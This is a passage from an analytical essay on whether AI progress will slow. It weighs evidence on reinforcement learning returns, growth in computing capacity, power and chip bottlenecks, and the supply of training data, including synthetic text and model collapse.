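| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. But o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, so it can stay flat while capability rises.

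*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how much progress happens outside pretraining. Among reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, the ECI score at a fixed pretraining loss rises 52% as fast as the best score (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a complete halt in pretraining would roughly halve the pace of progress.

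### The turn to reinforcement learning and inference compute

OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 with two graphs. One showed accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rising as the company used more compute for reinforcement learning. The other showed accuracy rising as the model used more inference compute on each question. Both lines were nearly straight with compute on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase in compute raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. The new methods had diminishing returns from the beginning, as pretraining did.

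The two methods also depend on each other. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to use long chains of reasoning well. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compares Claude Sonnet 3.6 with 3.7. It attributes a modest part of the improvement to better answers at the same length, and most of it to chains of reasoning about 30 times as long.

Reinforcement learning at first used little compute compared with pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on it for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. At that stage, OpenAI could use more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1 without a comparable rise in the total cost of training.

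### Ord's case for a one-off gain

Ord argues that gains like these cannot keep coming from so little compute, starting with the slopes of OpenAI's two graphs. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Later results fit this pattern. Across the training of o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 26% to 88%. On another test, o3, trained with ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, needed about a third as many tokens to do equally well.

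Ord compares this with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier studies suggest that matching such a step takes about 1,000 times more inference compute, or three tenfold increases. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference does, it would need six, or a millionfold increase in compute, to match the step.

A millionfold increase is possible only from a tiny base. Suppose pretraining costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs 1. Multiplying the reinforcement learning cost by ten raises the total from 101 to 110, an increase of 9%. Doing it again raises the total to 200, and a third time raises it to 1,100, or 5.5 times as much. In July 2025 xAI presented a chart suggesting that training Grok 4 had already used as much reinforcement learning as pretraining, measured by cost. Another millionfold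 increase from there would mean replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five new data centres of the same size. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability as reinforcement learning grew another 10 to 100 times, and then an end to cheap gains. Developers could still buy performance with inference compute, but they would pay for it every time someone used the model.

Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect poor returns from reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write a million tokens and learn only whether the final result was right. Ord calculates that on tasks like METR's, this amounts to less than one bit of information per million tokens. But the comparison doesn't account for how useful each bit is. Learning that an approach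 to a programming problem worked could be more useful than learning to predict many commas.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer reasoning productive, but considers Ord's figure of 10,000 very uncertain. It comes from a few points on graphs that OpenAI published without compute figures. Better training methods can also change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a newer recipe improved more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as a common older one, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. Doubling the slope would halve the number of tenfold increases needed, so Ord's 10,000 would become 100 and his million would become 1,000.

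Training can also reduce the computation that reasoning needs. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes training that rewards correct answers but penalises long reasoning. On some tests, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its reasoning again to reach higher scores.

### A ceiling that moves

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure returns to reinforcement learning directly. They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

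R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, and A is the ceiling it would approach with unlimited compute. C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the amount that gives half of the possible gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. In the final recipe, B was about 2. At that steepness, spending twice C_mid gives 80% of the possible gain, four times gives 94%, and eight times gives 98%, so compute beyond that adds almost nothing. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted the results of the next 50,000.

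This plateau is real, but it applies to one model, one training recipe and one set of problems. In one comparison, using more precise numbers in part of the calculation raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the usual variation of 0.02 between runs. Longer reasoning and larger batches of problems also raised it. A larger model surpassed a smaller model's best performance using a sixth of the compute for reinforcement learning.

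Better pretraining improves the results of reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that pretraining loss predicts how well models perform after reinforcement learning. In its smallest models, which had 20 million parameters, pretraining loss also predicted the best performance that reinforcement learning could reach. If frontier models behave the same way, the rapid fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 should have raised that limit for its models.

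Reinforcement learning may only make a model more reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally. Nesov argued in 2025 that, if so, the potential of reinforcement learning depends on the pretrained model, and progress could slow sharply after 2028 if pretraining also slowed. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem, both before and after reinforcement learning. If the model solves as many problems in 1,024 attempts before the training as it does after, the training may have added no new ability.

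The results are mixed. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models of 12 and 14 billion parameters on 48,000 mathematics problems. After training, the models usually solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a task that the original models rarely solved, the larger model improved from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024. In a separate comparison, 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model, though the original might have found some of those strategies with more attempts. Meta reports that both first-attempt success and success within 16 attempts rose steadily as it trained Muse Spark, and that the model improved on tasks outside its training, but 16 attempts are too few to show whether training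 added new abilities.

### Has the cheap phase ended?

Both the forecast that time horizons would grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027 and Ord's argument rely on the fact that reinforcement learning can grow faster than the total budget only while it is a small part of that budget.

Compute for reinforcement learning grew about tenfold from o1 to o3, and Ord's comparisons suggest another tenfold increase from o3 to GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. That is two tenfold increases in 11 months. If total training compute grows fivefold a year, reinforcement learning can grow only about fivefold a year once it makes up most of the total. By a rough calculation, its contribution to capability would then grow about a third as fast as before, unless the methods improved.

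No such slowdown had appeared by November 2026. This counts against Ord's broader worry that developers were losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. It is weaker evidence about his estimate of the returns to reinforcement learning, because he allowed for another 10- to 100-fold increase and because pretraining improved so quickly in 2026. Kaplan expects that if pretraining alone hit a limit, companies would scale up reinforcement learning, so he evidently does not think reinforcement learning is exhausted.

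To test Ord's estimate properly, outsiders would need to know how much compute each new model used for pretraining and for reinforcement learning, and how well it performed at a fixed amount of inference compute. OpenAI's loss figures include none of this, but they do show that the premise of a lasting stall in pretraining was wrong.

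## Can the supply of computing power keep growing?

The supply of computing power can keep growing, but probably not as fast as in the past four years. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same amount of arithmetic. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

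Total capacity tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were new that year. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total must grow more slowly, approaching 2.5-fold a year as well. The table projects the following years, ignoring the retirement of old chips.

| Year | Added (millions) | Total at year end (millions) | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 3.0-fold |
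| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 2.7-fold |
| 2027 | 83 | 137 | 2.6-fold |
| 2028 | 208 | 345 | 2.5-fold |

Growth in computing capacity has already begun to slow. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth over the previous year at 2.6-fold. Over four years, growth of 3.3-fold a year would multiply capacity by 119, and growth of 2.5-fold would multiply it by 39. That is a large slowdown in an input, but capacity would still grow quickly. Even if additions stayed at the 2026 level in the table, total capacity would rise by 63% in 2027 and 38% in 2028.

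It is less clear whether the additions are slowing too. Epoch AI found some signs of this, but they were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July. By contrast, the computing power of the Google chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

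### Why the leading developers grow faster

The largest AI developers have increased their computing power faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, from 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Even then, OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, image generators and smaller companies' models.

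This can't continue for long. If two companies with a 20% share quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years. If the total grows only 2.6-fold, they will need all of it in less than four years. From then on, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total.

The industry would struggle to increase its computing power fourfold a year. The biggest cloud companies have been raising their capital expenditure by about 70% a year, and a dollar has bought about 30% more computing power each year. At those rates, the amount of computing power added each year grows about 2.2-fold (1.7 × 1.3). Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would require AI capital expenditure to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

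### Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, about 10,000 times the size of the run that produced GPT-4. Apart from training data, it considered these limits:

| Limit | Largest feasible run in 2030, in operations |
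|---|---|
| Electric power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electric power across many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Delays inside the training run | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first, followed by chips.

### Electric power

Epoch AI estimated the power requirement by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose training used 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be about 5,000 times as large. More efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of 4, less precise arithmetic by 2 and longer training by 3, for a combined factor of 24. The run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama, or roughly 6 gigawatts. That is half a per cent of American generating capacity, but several times what the largest aluminium smelters use.

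Companies now plan to expand faster than Epoch AI expected. In its central estimate, Epoch AI projected that all AI data centres in the United States would have about 30 gigawatts in 2030, and that the best-supplied company would have a third of that. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and has forecast a "low double-digit" number for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI would pass the 2030 estimate for the best-supplied company three years early. Plans can be delayed, though, and a company can't use all of its capacity for a single training run.

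Individual sites are also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. The separate record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. These rates amount to 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold growth a year, so computing per watt at the largest sites has grown about 1.4-fold a year. In 2024, Epoch AI assumed that chips would improve 1.28-fold a year.

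Time is a more serious obstacle than cost. Epoch AI estimated that the power infrastructure for a 2030 training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips. It also estimated that a developer could build a gas or solar plant in under two years. But a new transmission line takes about ten years, and new American power plants had recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection. A developer can avoid some of these delays by generating electricity on site.

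### Chips, packaging and memory

An AI chip has three main parts that can run short. The logic die does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory hold the model's parameters and feed them to the die fast enough to keep it busy. Advanced packaging joins the die and the memory with very dense wiring.

Packaging was the tightest of the three in late 2024. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, expanded its packaging capacity much faster than the 60% a year it had planned. The midpoints of Epoch AI's year-end ranges are about 14,500 wafers a month for 2023, 37,500 for 2024 and 70,000 for 2025, so capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025.

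Memory then became scarce. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three major suppliers had effectively sold out and that the shortage would probably last through 2027. Some customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three. Newer chips worsen the shortage because they need more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. The shortage may have limited growth, but additions to computing capacity still grew about 2.5-fold a year.

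Logic dies will probably be the next bottleneck. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips took more than 90% of the world's supply of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Most of the remaining logic went into phones, personal computers and networking equipment. For a while, AI companies can get more by outbidding those buyers, which is much quicker than building a factory.

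A rough calculation suggests that AI could need the entire wafer supply by 2029 or 2030 if the computing power added each year keeps growing 2.5-fold annually. The calculation assumes that computing power per wafer grows 1.35-fold a year, a figure proposed by a commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*. AI would then need about 1.85 times as many wafers each year. Starting from 12% of the supply in 2025, it would need about three-quarters of today's supply in 2028 and more than all of it in 2029. If supply grew by 20% a year, the top of Epoch AI's 2024 range, AI would need all of it in 2030. Phone makers won't give up all their wafers, so shortages would begin earlier. New factories could ease the shortages, but they take years to build.

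### Delays inside a training run

Very large training runs face a speed limit that more chips can't remove. Training goes through the data in batches. Many chips can process one batch in parallel, but the model must finish it before starting the next, and the layers of the model must run one after another. Larger batches mean fewer of them to process, but beyond a certain size, the extra data in each batch improves the model very little.

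Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 700 trillion parameters in nine months. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the model needs 14 quadrillion tokens. Splitting them into batches of 60 million gives about 233 million batches, so each must finish in a tenth of a second. Epoch AI estimated that every layer needs at least 120 microseconds per batch, because chips take time to start each calculation and to exchange the results. A tenth of a second is therefore enough for about 850 layers. The whole run would take 6 × 10³¹ operations, and a larger one would not finish in nine months.

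Epoch AI's range is so wide because the limit falls with delays between servers and rises with larger batches. If the largest runs reached 10²⁶ operations in 2025 and grew fivefold a year, they would reach the bottom of the range, 3 × 10³⁰, in about 2031. Developers can also raise the limit by connecting more chips directly to one another. Epoch AI's 2024 calculation assumed groups of eight, and Nvidia has since sold racks that connect 72.

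### The lead-time argument

Epoch AI now expects compute to grow less smoothly than it estimated in 2024. In 2025 it argued that growth would soon slow because larger projects take longer. Investors are unlikely to commit a trillion dollars at once without knowing what it will earn. They will probably increase spending about tenfold at a time and see how the resulting products sell before the next increase. The lead time between deciding to build capacity and being able to use it grows with each increase.

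| What a developer must do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
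| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI inferred from these figures that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. It estimated that OpenAI had at least $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI forecast that longer lead times would delay it until around 2035.

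The rule produces a delay of about 1.8 years, not five. It adds a year for each tenfold increase, and growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 tenfold increases. At 2.2-fold annual growth from mid-2025, OpenAI would reach $1 trillion in late 2030, and the delay would push that to the second half of 2032. A stricter version, in which each tenfold increase takes a year longer than the one before, gives 2033. Elsewhere in the same article, Epoch AI puts the extra time at eight months per tenfold increase, which would shorten the delay to 1.2 years.

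The assumed growth rate also now looks too low. Epoch AI had based it on OpenAI's spending, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. By November 2026, Epoch AI found that spending on compute was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If OpenAI's compute grew threefold a year from $15 billion in mid-2025, it would reach $1 trillion in the spring of 2029, or early 2031 with the 1.8-year delay.

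The developers have partly avoided long lead times by renting data centres that other companies had already built. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI's table, renting is the main option only below $30 million. xAI had also built Colossus 1 in 122 days, compared with the one to two years that a data centre of that size typically takes.

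Renting doesn't remove the lead time for the industry, because somebody still has to build the data centre and make the chips. It lets one developer grow quickly while others have spare capacity, and that spare capacity is shrinking. So the argument may have been premature for OpenAI and Anthropic but still turn out to be right for total capacity. Total capacity is growing more slowly, which fits the argument, but the end of the 2023 surge could also explain the slowdown. Epoch AI also said training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for one or two more years if developers gave training a larger share of their compute.

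### What happens if spending stops rising

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov estimates that the computing power of the largest AI training systems grows about 3.55-fold a year, from 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips for GPT-4 in 2022 to between 400,000 and 500,000 much faster chips at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Their cost grows 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considers just about plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he considers implausible unless AI has become a transformative commercial success.

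Once spending on each system stops rising, its computing power can grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year. Nesov expects this slowdown to begin between 2027 and 2029. The computing power of the largest systems would grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050.

Several commenters expected a milder slowdown. One argued that Nvidia's profit margins would shrink once demand stopped growing so fast, making data centres 30 to 60% cheaper. Nesov replied that this could happen only once and would shorten the 22 years by at most 2.8. Another commenter started from chip production. If production grew 1.3-fold a year and chips improved 1.2-fold, computing power would grow about 1.56-fold a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years. In both versions, growth in training compute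 would still slow sharply.

Nesov's description of the present has held up well, since the record for computing capacity at a single data centre is growing 3.3-fold a year. The slowdown will depend on whether AI companies can keep paying for larger systems. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that money was not the immediate obstacle that year, at least for Anthropic.

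### Demand is growing faster than supply

Evidence from 2026 points to a shortage of computing power rather than a surplus that would give companies good reason to stop building. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion that year and still not buy enough compute to meet demand.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many output tokens per second the world's newest Nvidia chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large model that anyone can download. The estimate is about 20 billion for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. It falls to about 500 million for requests with 128,000 tokens of input, which are common when AI agents work on large programs, because the chips must process and store far more text for every request.

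Epoch AI estimated demand by assuming that every software engineer who uses AI daily uses as much as engineers at Apple may use, or as much as the average Meta employee does. Together, these engineers would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The chips could easily meet that demand with short requests, but perhaps not with long ones.

Growth rates matter more than these levels. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that Google and other providers process has grown about tenfold a year. Even if demand were a tenth of supply today, it would catch up in about two years at those rates. The comparison is uncertain because token counts combine tokens from large models with tokens from small ones, which need far less compute, and providers changed their prices during the period.

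Rising prices and rationing suggest a shortage. The hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% by May 2026, and Anthropic had reduced its customers' quotas at busy times. Supply for AI agents has since improved faster than the May estimate implied. Epoch AI reported in November that the capacity to run them had grown 4.6-fold in a year. That was nearly twice the growth in computing capacity, but less than half the tenfold growth in tokens. When chips are scarce, a developer has to choose between serving its customers and training its next model, so growth in training compute could slow even while total capacity keeps growing.

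## Will the supply of training data run out?

Developers will probably use up the public stock of good human-written text around the end of this decade. They can then reuse that text, train on other kinds of data or have models generate more text. The shortage would stall progress only if these substitutes worked badly and developers stopped finding ways for models to learn more from each token.

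### Estimating the date

Researchers estimate the date by comparing the stock of usable text with the size of the largest training sets. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, start from Google's index of about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

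A simulation that lets each of these numbers vary gives a median of 510 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues assume that only 10 to 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to use. They then multiply the usable amount by 3 to 5, because a model can usefully train on the same text several times. This gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

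In mid-2024 the largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. The stock was growing by between 0 and 10% a year. Taking 5%, the two curves cross after t years, when:

10 × 2.4^t = 300 × 1.05^t

The solution is t = ln 30 / ln(2.4/1.05) ≈ 4.1 years, which puts the date in the summer of 2028. The date would be 1.3 years earlier with a stock of 100 trillion tokens and 1.5 years later with 1,000 trillion, so even a tenfold error in the stock moves it by less than three years. Villalobos and colleagues average this trend with a projection based on compute and also get a median of 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. The date would be about a year earlier if developers trained models on roughly twice as much text as the Chinchilla ratio recommends, to make them smaller and cheaper to run.

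### Why the first estimate was too early

In 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out in about 2024. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected that low-quality text would run out in 2032 or 2040 and images in 2039 or 2046, depending on the method. The group did not predict a stall, and in a poll its team estimated a 20% chance that lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

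The 2022 estimate counted only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, roughly half of it from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train models better than curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold. The finding that models can train on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of 2 to 5.

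The 2022 date was clearly wrong, since Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 2025. The 2024 estimate could still prove right. On its trend, the largest training sets would have reached about 80 trillion tokens by November 2026. Most published figures are well below that. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 33 trillion for DeepSeek's largest model, and *Motif 3* (2026) gives 12.5 trillion for a model focused on Korean. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only 23 trillion for the smaller model released with it. The leading companies rarely publish the size of their training sets, so the maximum is unknown.

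A second estimate uses compute. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that text will run out when training runs reach about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it would take 2.9 years to increase the remaining hundredfold, reaching the limit in mid-2028. Text would last a few months longer if about half of Grok 4's compute went into reinforcement learning, which needs little human text.

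### Repeating and filtering text

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises experiments in which training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text. The gains from further passes fade quickly. The main danger is overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else.

Better training methods reduce overfitting. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained models repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. For a model with 257 million parameters, a much stronger penalty on large parameter values lowered the loss on unseen text from 3.88 to 3.42. Adding a second copy of the text with random tokens hidden helped further, as much as having 1.3 times the data would. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined repetition with stronger penalties, larger models and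 ensembles, which are groups of separately trained models that make predictions together. With unlimited compute, this combination would need 5.17 times less data than the ordinary method.

These experiments used at most a few hundred million tokens, around 100,000 times fewer than DeepSeek-V4 used. Repetition may help less at that scale because, as a commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* points out, a very large collection already explains the same ideas in many different wordings. The effective stock of 300 trillion tokens already counts several passes over the text, so only gains beyond those would postpone the date.

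Filtering improves the text but leaves less of it. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues describe, keeping about 10% of a raw web collection gave the best results. Adding the rest was no better than repeating that 10%. The researchers expect only modest further gains from choosing data more carefully, since this kind of pruning helped less than tripling the data.

### Images and video

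Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, counting each image or second of video as 30 tokens. Adding both to the effective stock of text would make the stock 6.5 times as large. At the growth rates above, this would delay the crossing by only 2.3 years. Epoch AI suggested in 2025 that such data might increase the stock tenfold or more. A tenfold increase would delay the crossing by 2.8 years.

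Both estimates assume that a token of video is as useful as a token of text, which nobody has established. Raschka reports in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* that the Chinese company Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by training an existing text model on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images. The model was strong, but it is hard to tell how much the images helped without a comparison model trained on 15 trillion tokens of text alone.

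### Text written by models

Synthetic data, which models generate, already makes up much of some training sets. Web and question-answering text accounts for 5.3 of the about 21.6 terabytes of pretraining data for *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open model. Most of the rest is worked reasoning, rewritten text and generated tasks. Tramel, who tracks synthetic data in open models, lists more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large, which trained on 17 trillion, and 2.5 trillion for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which trained on 25 trillion.

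Much synthetic training text is rewritten human writing. Nvidia made Nemotron's synthetic data by having another model rewrite web pages using five different prompts. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which rewriting pages in more structured styles made pretraining about three times as fast. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) also trains the rewriting model, rewarding it for staying faithful to the source and for producing text that helps the model that trains on it.

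AI models can write enough text to train on. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. But training on this text may teach models nothing new, or make them worse.

### Model collapse

Model collapse is the decline that can occur when each generation of models trains on the output of the one before. The output becomes more uniform and less realistic, and rare things tend to disappear first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain bird, and each new model trains only on 1,000 documents generated by its predecessor. There is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that none of those documents mentions the bird, in which case no later model can learn about it.

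Small errors also accumulate. Suppose a model learns only the average length of a sentence, and each generation trains on the same number of sentences, all written by the previous model. Every generation adds a new sampling error, so after ten generations the variance of the error is ten times what it was after the first. If developers instead keep the original human sentences and add each model's output to them, the variance after ten generations is only 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100 ≈ 1.55 times what it was after the first, and it stays below 1.65 times however many generations follow.

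Collapse is therefore a danger mainly when synthetic text replaces human text. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing in human data, or using more varied data, reduced the damage. In others they cite, repeated training on synthetic data brought shrinking gains or even losses. Developers can also train on machine-written text by accident, because the web now contains so much of it. DeepSeek says it removes mass-produced and templated pages to reduce the risk of collapse.

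### Tasks with checkable answers

Checking a model's answers adds information that the answers alone lack. If a program runs the model's code and keeps only the solutions that pass tests, the next round of training uses better examples than the model produces on average. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry, a system for solving geometry problems, entirely on synthetic data.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks needs very little human text. Epoch AI reports an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 used tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems and answers, and generated trillions of tokens of its own attempts at the problems. That is roughly 100,000 generated tokens for every human one. The method is harder to use for a historical essay or a business plan, because no program can reliably check whether the result is good, although another model can grade it.

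### Why sparse models need more text

Sparse models may reach the limit sooner. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion, about 3%, for each token. This saves compute, but a sparse model needs more text for each active parameter. In experiments that Nesov cites in *Slowdown After 2028*, the best ratio of tokens to active parameters was about three times that of an ordinary (dense) model when one parameter in eight was active, and six times when one in 32 was.

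Nesov starts from the 40 tokens per parameter that Meta found best for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a run with compute C and r tokens per active parameter needs about √(C × r / 6) tokens.

| Model | Tokens per active parameter | Text for 4 × 10²⁷ operations | Text for 5 × 10²⁸ operations |
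|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, Chinchilla ratio | 20 | 115 trillion | 410 trillion |
| Dense, Llama ratio | 40 | 163 trillion | 577 trillion |
| One parameter in 8 active | 120 | 283 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| One parameter in 32 active | 240 | 400 trillion | 1,414 trillion |

Nesov thought a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations would be possible in 2026. With that much compute, the sparsest model in the table would need more than the entire effective stock of 300 trillion tokens. A dense model trained at the Chinchilla ratio could use twelve times as much compute as the sparse model before it needed the whole stock. If compute grows fivefold a year, the sparse model would therefore reach that limit about a year and a half sooner.

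DeepSeek has not reached this point. V4-Pro's pretraining took about 10²⁵ operations. By Nesov's ratio, the best amount of data for that much compute is 20 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek used 33 trillion. But a sparse model trained with as much compute as Grok 4 would need about 140 trillion tokens.

A developer who runs short of text can also make the model larger or less sparse. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that enlarging models while the text stays at 300 trillion tokens could bring gains equivalent to up to 100 times more compute before progress levels off. They used the Chinchilla formula, which assumes that a shortage of text harms models of all sizes equally. Xu and colleagues found that a shortage harms larger models more, so the gains may end sooner.

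### Getting more from each token

Data may never become a serious bottleneck if better methods keep making each token more useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Ho and colleagues that most algorithmic progress has been "data-augmenting", meaning it had the same effect as adding data. Such progress can come from better datasets and from models that learn more from the same text.

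Villalobos and colleagues cite another estimate by Ho and colleagues, that new methods cut the compute needed for a given result about 2.5-fold a year. If that entire gain worked like extra data, the effective amount of data was growing about sixfold a year (2.4 × 2.5). After new text ran out, it would still grow 2.5-fold a year, so growth in this one input would slow but not stop. The 2.5-fold estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.3-fold to 6.3-fold, and methods may improve more slowly once datasets stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues also cite several researchers who expect a shortage of good data to hold back capabilities.

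### Is data holding back frontier models now?

A developer could test whether data or compute is the tighter limit by training one model with twice as much new human text and another on the old text with twice as much compute. If the first improved much more, data would be the tighter limit. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* gives a formula for determining whether compute, data or model size is limiting a training run. Outsiders can't apply it to frontier models without knowing how much text each model trained on and how often that text was repeated.

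Spending is a less direct sign of a data shortage. In 2024 the leading laboratories spent far more on compute than on data, and Villalobos and colleagues expected that to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so a reversal would require very large payments for text, expert work and new tasks.

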